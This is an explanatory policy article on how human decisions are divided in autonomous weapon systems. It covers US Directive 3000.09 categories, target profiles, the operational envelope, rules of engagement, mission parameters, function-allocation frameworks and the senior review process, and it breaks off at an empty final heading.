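# Which decisions in an autonomous military system stay with humans: operational envelope, rules of engagement and mission parameters

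## What has to be decided before an autonomous weapon fires

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once a person has activated it. Warships have carried guns that can do this since 1980, and drones that find and attack radars date from the early 1990s. Because nobody approves each strike, people exercise most of their control beforehand. They decide what the weapon will treat as a target, where it is reliable enough to use, what force their government permits and what a given mission is for.

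### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is the standing policy for American forces, and the White House ordered a review of it in 2026. States have not agreed on an international definition, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026), and the American one turns on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The directive has these categories:

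- An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself after activation. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on what it finds. It looks for enemy radars that are transmitting and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous in the American sense.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same while an operator watches, able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a gun on American and allied warships, can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012).
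- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, homes on an aircraft that the pilot has already picked out and judged hostile.

The US Department of Defense's directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon rather than an intermediate category. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted this in the directive's first version, and the department kept the classification when it reissued the policy.

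The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is harder to draw, and it depends on how loosely an operator may "select" targets. For the department, a specific target group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, distinguishes a weapon that flies to a suspected location to strike an artillery battery there, which is engaging a target group, from one that flies into enemy-held territory to hunt for artillery, which is not. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether an operator has still selected the tanks if the swarm then searches for them one by one.

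Weapons with the same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how they are used. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Its chief executive told an interviewer in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drones are therefore semi-autonomous in use, but a change of procedure could make them autonomous. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a force has used a weapon autonomously. Some analysts think that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this.

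### Target profiles

An autonomous weapon needs a rule for what counts as a target, called a target profile. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised pattern, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be as crude as a pressure-fused land mine, whose profile is one number, the weight that sets it off. The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, but the US department leaves them out of its directive.

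A pilot who fires an AMRAAM knows which aircraft she means to hit. The crew that launches a radar-hunting drone knows the target profile, the search area and how long the drone can stay up, but not which radar it will attack. That depends on which radar the enemy happens to switch on while the drone is near, which also determines the time and place of the strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that users of these weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, what exactly will trigger a strike, when and where it will land, or who else it will affect. Better sensors make the weapon less likely to mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but the user still cannot know which launcher it will encounter.

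A profile also describes a target's physical pattern, not its legal status. A warship is always a military objective, but a lorry is one only while its load or use makes it one, and it may look the same either way. Armed forces have mostly dealt with this by using autonomous weapons where targets are easy to judge. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. It also sees these limits loosening as armed forces buy loitering munitions and use AI in targeting. In its view, a commander must judge before activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful.

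### From policy to strike

The person who launches the weapon has usually had no say in its profile. That choice belongs to an earlier point in a long chain. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), from talks under a treaty on conventional weapons, lists the points at which people and machines meet. The list starts with political direction before development and ends with assessment after use. Directive 3000.09 names the American office-holders for much of it. With the rules of engagement and the mission order added, the chain looks roughly like this:

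| Decision | Who takes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Political leaders and the defence ministry | Whether to have such weapons, and what human role to require |
| Design | Military services and their contractors; in the US, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development | Sensors, target profile, controls, ways to stop the weapon |
| Training | Developers, for any machine-learning software; the services, for operators | What the software recognises and what the operators understand about it |
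| Testing | The services and the department's test offices; senior officials then approve or refuse fielding | Where, and against what, the weapon works |
| Rules of engagement | Political and military authorities | When, where, against whom and how forces may use force |
| Mission order | The commander and staff | Targets, area, time and conditions for aborting |
| Activation | A commander with release authority, through an operator | That the weapon goes live here and now |
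| Supervision | The operator, where the design and the communications allow it | Whether to stop an engagement |
| Review | The unit, investigators and the weapon's developers | Whether the weapon struck what people intended, and what to change |

Decisions in one row narrow the choices in the next. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, trace the same influence between the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command. Early decisions left little choice later with the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine that Deveraux describes. It lay on the seabed listening for submarines and launched a torpedo when it acquired one. Its designers had made it ignore surface ships. The navy wanted to keep Soviet submarines out of the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and that determined where the mines would go. Once a mine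 was active, it could detect, classify and attack with nobody watching. An officer who wanted to spare a particular submarine could do little beyond choosing where and when to lay the mine.

### Envelope, rules of engagement and mission parameters

Testing, rules of engagement and the mission order each limit the weapon. These limits are easy to confuse because all of them can involve places, times and targets.

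The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which the system has been shown to work and the authorities permit its use. These conditions cover terrain, weather, target types, duration and communications. The US Department of Defense requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its design, testing, certification and approval. A new version may need a new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

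Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from political and military authorities about the use of force. They apply to riflemen and drone crews alike, and authorities can change them overnight without modifying the weapon.

Mission parameters are the limits a commander sets for one use of the system. The department requires that a weapon complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that it break off or seek operator input if it cannot. Deveraux proposes that staffs work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the system may run without human contact, and that they narrow the list of permitted targets to suit the weapon and the phase of the operation.

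Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions to watch a road. Tests have shown that they recognise tanks in open country, by day and by night. The rules of engagement allow attacks on enemy armour anywhere in the sector. The mission order confines the munitions to one stretch of the road until 06:00, when friendly troops will start to advance along it. At 06:20 a munition destroys an enemy tank there. It recognised the tank correctly in conditions the tests had covered, and the rules of engagement allowed the attack, but the strike broke the mission parameters and could have killed the friendly troops. If the strike had happened at 05:00, during a ceasefire that nobody had told the drone crew about, it would have broken only the rules of engagement. If it had happened at 05:00 with no ceasefire but in a blizzard, which the tests never covered, it would only have been outside the operational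 envelope.

The limits also differ in who can change them, if anyone can. A commander can extend a deadline and a higher authority can loosen the rules of engagement, but an order can't make a sensor work in snow.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate more often sorts these weapons by the human's position relative to a decision "loop". In Human Rights Watch's 2012 version, a human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force while supervised by an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input or interaction. The Congressional Research Service matches these to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories.

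Deveraux reports an objection from Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who was his department's first chief responsible AI ethics officer. Chapa holds that the scheme "muddles more than it clarifies", because whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) illustrates this with the AMRAAM. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. If the loop covers only that last stretch, the human is outside it, but the same missile has a human in the loop if the loop also includes the pilot's decision to fire.

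The essay also objects that loop language starts from the machine's task and fits the person around it, when planners should settle the person's task first. According to the essay, US policy commits to keeping a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, although American officials often tell audiences that the policy always does so. For other weapons, the directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control.

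T. X. Hammes takes the objection further in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. He calls "out of the loop" a bad definition because even a land mine has a designer who chose what sets it off and a soldier who chose where to bury it. Deveraux likewise concludes that humans are always in control of these weapons because they design them, task them and decide when and where to use them. But if designing and burying a mine amount to control, then every weapon has always been under control, and the term is no use for telling careful use from reckless use. Mines are also an awkward example, as most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines because they killed civilians.

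The scheme can also make a weapon seem to be under more human control than it is. C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has only half a second to veto a decision, and few operators are willing to overrule the machine, according to the defence analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch. The scheme would still class that operator as on the loop. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that most participants in the international debate agreed human control should mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment. At the UN talks in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control across a weapon's whole life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

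Chapa's objection does not affect a more useful distinction, between setting limits and acting within them. People choose the profile, the area and the hours, and the weapon picks the object and the moment within those limits. How much the weapon decides depends on how tight the limits are. In a 2018 working paper that Deveraux cites, the United States imagined an autonomous weapon that could operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and compared it to artillery fire on the same ground. If the whole complex is a lawful target, it hardly matters which building the weapon picks. If the same weapon is given a profile for wheeled vehicles and a town to search, most of the questions a soldier would want answered before firing are left to the software or never considered.

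## How defence and engineering guidance divides the decisions

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before armed drones existed. In this process, called function allocation, they decide which of a system's tasks people will do, which machines will do and which the two will share. Guidance on autonomous weapons borrows from this work and has some of the same problems.

### Abilities, levels and mission phases

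The oldest method compares the abilities of people and machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were advising on air traffic control, listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases and making judgments. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

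A designer who applies such a list to a ship's air defence gun gives tracking and aiming to the machine and leaves the crew to decide whether a doubtful aircraft is hostile. The method is quick, but its results go out of date. Computers now store far more than any person and recognise many patterns better, so some of the tasks that Fitts gave to people have already moved to machines. Because the list's only test is ability, it also has no place for a reserved decision, one that only a person may make however capable the machine is. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added the objection that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, plus the job of watching the machine for rare faults, which people do badly.

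Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the two columns with a scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. On the air defence gun, the radar picks up an object, software works out whether it is heading for the ship, someone or something decides to fire, and the gun fires. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the decision stage the scale has ten levels:

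1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
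10. It acts and ignores the person.

The designer picks a level of automation for each stage, then checks how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer next considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The three researchers were more willing to automate information gathering than the choice of action where mistakes are serious.

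For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. A level 5 weapon waits for a human to approve each target, which makes it semi-autonomous under American definitions. A level 6 weapon fires unless somebody objects, which makes it operator-supervised and autonomous. But the scale doesn't measure how long the operator has to object. C-RAM, the land-based gun that gives its operator half a second, is at level 6, and so is a weapon that waits ten minutes. The scale also covers only a machine already at work on a task, so it omits the earlier decisions of the engineer who wrote the target profile and the officer who drew the search area.

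The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US defence department, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. A single level also cannot describe a division of work that changes during a mission and differs across the chain of command. An armed drone may fly to its patrol area unaided, share the search with a sensor operator, leave the attack entirely to the crew and fly itself home if the radio link fails. During the same hours, a section leader may be reassigning drones with help from software while a headquarters plans the next day by hand.

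The board proposed describing a system by level of command, by phase of mission and by the trade-offs in its design, such as efficiency against thoroughness. This produces a chart of tasks that shows where work passes between machine and person. The chart describes a system better than a level of autonomy does, but it is a poor basis for a prohibition because it doesn't show which tasks a person must keep. Officials who approve or refuse weapons also need a threshold they can apply before anyone has planned a mission. Four months after the board reported, the department issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which set fixed categories. These are narrower than the levels of autonomy the board disliked, because they depend on one function, the selection and engagement of targets, and ignore how well a drone flies itself.

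### Stages in the life of a weapon

All three methods concentrate on the system in use, when often nobody can supervise it. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explain why in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The enemy or the weather may cut communications, an incoming missile may leave no time, or there may be more machines than people can watch or more information than they can absorb. Boardman and McNeish conclude that in such cases people have to exercise control in advance, by setting limits and instructions. Several groups have therefore divided the life of a weapon into stages and asked what people can decide at each.

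The most detailed division comes from the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) is a white paper meant to identify the technical groundwork for legal compliance and to establish who is responsible at each point. It has nine stages:

1. The period before anyone starts development
2. Research and design work
3. Procurement
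4. TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the work of showing that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose
5. Education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic considerations
7. Command and control at the operational level
8. Tactical employment
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Some stages must happen in order, but many overlap, and activities such as risk assessment continue throughout. Politics is listed at stage 6, after testing and training, though political leaders also decide at stage 1 whether to build the system.

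The NATO research group HFM-330, with members from Europe, the United States and Australia, spent four years on the same problem and divided it into six parts. The first, which covers law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture, influences the other five. Those are design and development; testing; training, rehearsal and mission planning; mission execution; and debrief. Boardman and McNeish write that design potentially has the greatest effect on the human role because engineers allocate functions at that stage. The group also expects forces to return to earlier stages, and they may have to redesign and retest a system quickly in the field if the operating environment changes radically.

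Britain submitted its own version to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2020. Diplomats call it the "sunrise" diagram, after its concentric layers. The inner layer lists six stages of a weapon's life, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer one shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. It is meant to show how many people affect what a weapon does and how unequal their influence is.

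These schemes correct the habit of looking only at the last person involved before a weapon fires, but they are less clear about who has authority. Dividing decisions into stages helps a defence ministry see when to consider a question. However, a scheme can give an engineer, a lawyer and a commander roles in the same weapon without settling whose decision prevails if they disagree. IEEE SA's separation of procurement from development helps because a ministry that buys a finished drone had no part in designing it, but can still refuse it or demand changes during procurement.

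### Six dimensions of control

A NATO exploratory team that preceded HFM-330 instead asked what a person needs to have control. It identified six dimensions, each a matter of degree. HFM-330 then drafted sample system requirements for each dimension, which a project could write into a specification and test before accepting delivery. The table paraphrases these requirements and applies them to a radar-hunting drone that has no link to its crew after launch.

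| Dimension | Sample requirement for the system | The radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Leave a trained person enough options to affect what the system does | The crew can choose whether, when and where to launch, and has no options afterwards |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Provide enough controls, including limits on time, place or permitted actions | The crew sets the search area and flight time beforehand |
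| Time | Allow enough time to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act | There may be hours before launch and there is none after it |
| Understanding of the situation | Supply information about the present and about the likely situation while the system runs unsupervised | The crew relies on intelligence that may be stale by the time of the strike |
| Understanding of the system | Supply information about the system's state | The crew can check the drone before launch but gets no reports from it in flight |
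| Prediction | Supply what a person needs to foresee the system's behaviour in that environment, and realistic training | The crew can foresee the type of radar the drone will attack, but not which one |

The drone's crew has a fair amount of control before launch and almost none afterwards, so the case for using the drone depends on how much could change during the flight. The crew can foresee most of what matters in a 20-minute flight over open sea, but not in a six-hour flight over a town. A supervised gun may have the opposite weakness. C-RAM gives its operator a view of the situation and a working veto, but too little time to decide.

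This is more useful than a demand for "meaningful" control, because engineers can build a display or a geographic limit and test it. But the draft requirements leave the hardest part to each project. They call for "sufficient time" and "sufficiently accurate" understanding, in square brackets, which the project must replace with its own measurable criteria and tests. An office under pressure to deliver could choose a number its weapon already meets. Boardman and McNeish say specific methods still need significant work. They also warn that people may control each system separately but lose control of the combination, for instance when one machine's output feeds another.

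The philosopher Steven Umbrello argued in 2021 that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is. That is a good reason not to rely on the operator. But a designer cannot know where a commander will send the weapon years later, so even with stringent control over design, the commander must still decide whether the weapon suits the place.

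### Grids, practices and checklists

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum (2021) arranged control measures in a grid, with three kinds of control as rows and three time periods as columns. Boardman and McNeish call it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature and filled it with examples, some of which appear here.

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
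|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | National AI policy, legal review of the weapon | Command structures, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical (people and organisations) | Training, function allocation | Standard procedures, recording who is responsible | Analysing incidents, reporting misuse |
| Technical | System requirements, testing, checks on training data | Limits on behaviour for a particular mission, monitoring | Using collected data to retrain the software |

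Military staff can use the grid to find gaps. For example, a force may have excellent test reports and legal advice but no procedure for an operator to report that a drone attacked something unexpected, which leaves a cell in the middle row empty. But the grid doesn't rank the cells, and a filled cell may contain a procedure that nobody follows.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) gives more guidance on what to do in each period. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark produced this toolkit with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They used a survey, interviews and workshops to collect suggestions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields, then sorted the suggestions by IEEE SA's nine stages. They define agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do,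 to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects the system's use.

The toolkit assigns 49 practices to particular stages. Of these, 11 belong before development begins and only six belong to operational command and tactical use combined. The early practices include setting the system's purpose, limiting where it may operate and what types of target it may attack, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Human intervention should increase with risk. Procurement officials should guard against suppliers' priorities displacing the military's, and testers should not rely on a vendor's results. At the time of use, the options include slowing the pace, overriding or switching off a system, and having several operators review a targeting decision. The toolkit recommends reviewing and testing software again when it is updated in service.

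Some participants in the AutoPractices Project thought that its definition of agency applied mainly to the moment of use, yet most of their answers were about the early stages. The project concludes that senior leaders may believe they have more agency than earlier decisions have left them. It distinguishes its advice from legal obligations and expects each ministry to work out its own version. The advice is broad because it has to cover software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them, so a ministry could adopt all 49 practices and still have no rule against activating a drone in a place where nobody has tested it.

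American naval researchers tried to get from concerns to something that a contract could enforce. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, worked for CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. They read almost 200 documents, including campaigns against autonomous weapons, targeting doctrine and material on facial recognition, self-driving cars and loan decisions, and extracted 4,641 risks. Then they removed duplicates, split entries that contained more than one idea, and dropped anything that autonomy did not cause, that raised no legal or ethical issue or that nobody could measure, test or act on. That left 565 "risk elements" in 13 categories, which they sent to defence department specialists for comment. The categories, in rough groups, are:

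- Law and language: common terminology, continuous legal accountability of a human being, and civil and natural rights in uses other than lethal weapons.
- The role of the machine: how far commanders can adjust its autonomy, whether autonomy brings enough military advantage to justify the added risk, command and control, and human-machine teaming, which covers the exercise of human judgment.
- The battlefield: the presence of protected people and objects, and the duration and geographic extent of the mission.
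- Preparation and records: adequate testing, training and education, audit logs from before the system enters service, and audit logs from operations.

Each risk element is written as a question. An acquisition office can turn it into a requirement that the system "shall" do something, and a commander can use the questions as a pilot uses a checklist before take-off. Stumborg and colleagues also recommended making technologies that enable ethical use a key performance parameter, the department's term for an attribute so essential that it must be measurable and testable.

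The researchers' sponsors wanted to know which decision-making capabilities should or must stay with humans and which could go to a machine. The 13 categories give the considerations for each case but leave the decision to the user. The researchers declined to rank them because importance depends on the operation. They explained that frequency would have been a bad guide, because only two of the documents mentioned the ability to recognise a surrender, which is clearly important in many situations. They also filtered for measurable concerns, which leaves little room for the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person, since no acceptance test could settle it.

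### The US senior review

The frameworks so far are advisory, but US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

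Before development, the officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must also have training and a display they can understand, and lawyers must have completed their review.

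The US Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or arrive in large numbers. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment and other objects, as targets.
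- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The Phalanx fits the second exemption when it shoots at missiles. A radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would need the review because it searches for targets instead of defending something. Any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets would also need the review. Exempt weapons still undergo testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of why the exemption applies.

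Whether a weapon needs review depends largely on how a force intends to use it. A force that intended to use Anduril's Altius drones only with an operator approving each attack could treat them as semi-autonomous and skip the review. If a commander later dropped the approval step, the exemption would no longer apply. The US Department of Defense therefore bars combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region or field, from using or modifying a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. This formally prevents commanders from bypassing the review, but the only difference between a reviewed weapon and an unreviewed one may be a setting and a written procedure.

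The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and any of the four officials who take part in the review may request a waiver. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them, but weapons must still be tested, reviewed for legality and used in line with the law of war. The directive does not define urgent need or set a date on which a waiver lapses. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping waivers and ambiguous terms when it revised the policy, but welcomed some added design constraints and review requirements.

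For years the review went largely unused. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021 that nobody had put forward a weapon that would require it. The exemptions probably explain part of this, since they cover the defensive guns and operator-selected missiles that the United States already had. Uncertainty about the procedure may also have contributed. In 2023 the department added a flowchart and a working group that advises whether a weapon needs the review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that this made an amorphous process clear enough for officials to follow, without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association read the change as a green light for commanders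 and project managers.

He has a point that a review nobody can work out how to complete may deter projects more effectively than a clear one. But it would deter careful and careless projects alike, and a programme office could avoid it by describing its weapon as semi-autonomous. A usable procedure at least gets the design reviewed by people outside the programme. The rules described here date from January 2023. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline.

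### Who holds each decision

The table below combines the American rules with the advice. "Binding" marks what American forces must do under the directive or under orders from their superiors. "Advice" marks a recommendation from Boardman and McNeish or The AutoPractices Project, which no force has to follow. The last column describes what the machine may do while people keep the decision.

| Decision | Who holds it | By what instrument | What the machine may do |
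|---|---|---|---|
| Target classes | The service proposes them and senior officials approve them, unless the weapon is exempt (binding) | Senior review (binding); a statement of permitted uses written before development (advice) | Attack what matches the approved profile; a substantially different target set needs a new review (binding) |
| Operational envelope | The service tests it, test officials oversee the work, and commanders must keep to it (binding) | Testing and approval for fielding (binding); criteria for when to retest (advice) | Operate in the approved conditions (binding); alert users when it is not working as planned (advice) |
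| Rules of engagement | Political and military authorities (binding) | Orders, which everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must obey (binding) | The directive has no rule on whether software may interpret them |
| Mission | The commander (binding) | Mission order (binding); limits on place, time and behaviour entered in the system (advice) | Choose the object and the moment within the commander's limits (binding) |
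| Change during the mission | The operator can stop an operator-supervised weapon (binding); the directive names nobody for other changes | Controls that switch functions on and off (binding); slowing down or adding a second reviewer (advice) | End the engagement or ask the operator if it cannot stay within the limits (binding) |
| Update | The service tests it; senior officials approve it again if it takes a reviewed weapon outside its approval (binding) | Retesting and, where needed, a new senior review (binding) | Collect data for engineers (binding where test officials direct it) |
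| Retirement | The directive names nobody; a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts (advice) | Documented review after use (advice) | Help to analyse recorded data (advice) |

The US Department of Defense directive is most specific about what a weapon is and how well it works. Officials can compare a new target set or algorithm with the approved one and send the weapon back for review. The directive covers rules of engagement and changes in flight in much less detail. The department requires people to follow the rules of engagement, but the directive does not specify who may change them or how a new rule reaches a drone that is already airborne. Other orders may cover this, but a force that relied on the directive alone would have no settled way to update an airborne drone when a ceasefire began.

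The directive addresses retirement only indirectly. It requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests, and a weapon that failed those tests might lose its approval. It gives no one the duty to ask whether an ageing system should be retired. The AutoPractices Project proposes that its panel compare results in use with the original risk assessment and record whether to keep, pause, update or discontinue the system.

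The guidance also varies in how binding it is. The directive is departmental policy. The Deputy Secretary approved it in 2023, and a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress. The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever the directive contains. Britain opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", but the research by Boardman and McNeish is not British policy. The NATO group's sample requirements bind a manufacturer only if a ministry puts them in a contract.

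Assigning a decision to a machine does not give the machine authority. Stumborg and colleagues changed their sponsors' phrase "ceding decision-making authority" to "transferring decision-making capabilities" because the legal consensus is that machines cannot hold authority or responsibility. When a drone picks one radar out of three, its software determines the choice, and the people who designed, approved and launched the drone are responsible for the result.

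## Setting the operational envelope

Engineers, testers and officials share responsibility for what a drone destroys because they set its operational envelope before any unit receives it. They work out what the users need, describe where the drone will operate, set limits on the conditions that matter, test it within those limits and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### From a need to a list of limits

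Under the US Department of Defense directive, combatant commanders identify the capabilities they lack and report them through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assesses the military requirement. A military service then designs the weapon. Suppose a commander needs to destroy tanks that move at night, 40 kilometres behind the front, where the enemy jams radio links. The weapon will have to fly for about an hour and recognise a tank in the dark without help from an operator.

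The service next describes what the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik calls the intended operating environment, the conditions for which developers are building the weapon. Makers of self-driving cars use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, hours and traffic that the software must handle. But a car company can confine its fleet to one mapped city and suspend service when it snows. An army's enemy partly decides where and when it fights, and its developers can't freely drive through enemy territory to collect images. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) quotes a Red Cross warning that representative, high-quality data for specific military tasks are scarce.

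In a talk in Brussels, Kwik (2026) said that a judgment about such a weapon depends on factors including the type of environment, how fast it changes, whether civilians are present, the training data, the interface, the condition of the operators and the culture of the institution. A list limited to terrain and weather would omit the last four. Trials with rested operators, for example, are poor evidence of how a crew will perform on its third night without sleep.

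For the tank-hunting munition, an invented but plausible list might start like this:

| Variable | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open country | Buildings hide parts of vehicles and bring civilian traffic |
| Light and weather | Day or night, no snow | The training images contain no snow |
| Targets | Three models of tank | Developers had enough images of only these |
| Other traffic | A few vehicles an hour | Each one is another chance of a mistake |
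| Duration | 60 minutes from launch | Fuel, and the age of the intelligence |
| Navigation | Satellite signal, or ten minutes without one | Position errors grow when the munition relies on its motion sensors |

The limits also interact. A sensor may cope with either darkness or rain alone but fail when they occur together, so developers have to set limits for combinations of conditions as well.

Older weapons had short lists of operational limits. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that air defence guns such as the Phalanx raised fewer concerns partly because they stay in a fixed position, so the user understands the surroundings and knows roughly where the gun will apply force. A gun mounted on a ship moves with it, but still fires only at what comes near. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, adds that the sea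 and the air contain fewer fixed objects and give a plainer background for identifying targets. Land mines were the exception among older weapons, and they caused serious humanitarian problems.

Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target in more environments. Each new environment needs its own evidence that the system works there, because a model that recognises tanks in one place may not recognise them in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

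### Who tests and who accepts the risk

The service that wants the weapon also tests it, though two Pentagon offices oversee the work. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, which engineers use to find faults and check the weapon against its specification. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for trials in realistic conditions and approves the test plans of major programmes. According to War on the Rocks, weapons exempt from the senior review also go through this evaluation. But the director evaluates only programmes under the office's oversight, so a cheap drone may get less outside scrutiny than a warship.

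Testing cannot remove all risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. A US Department of Defense directive defines the aim as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging targets. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. It calls for testing standards that match the potential consequences of a mistake, and makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

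The greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The directive applies Military Standard 882E, the department's system-safety standard, under which engineers grade each hazard by severity and likelihood. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. Only the programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, can accept a serious risk, and only the service's acquisition chief can accept a high one. A representative of the users must agree to any serious or high risk. For weapons that need the senior review, three more officials must approve fielding. The commander who launches the weapon years later can respect these judgments only if the limits set with them still accompany the weapon.

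### What testing can prove

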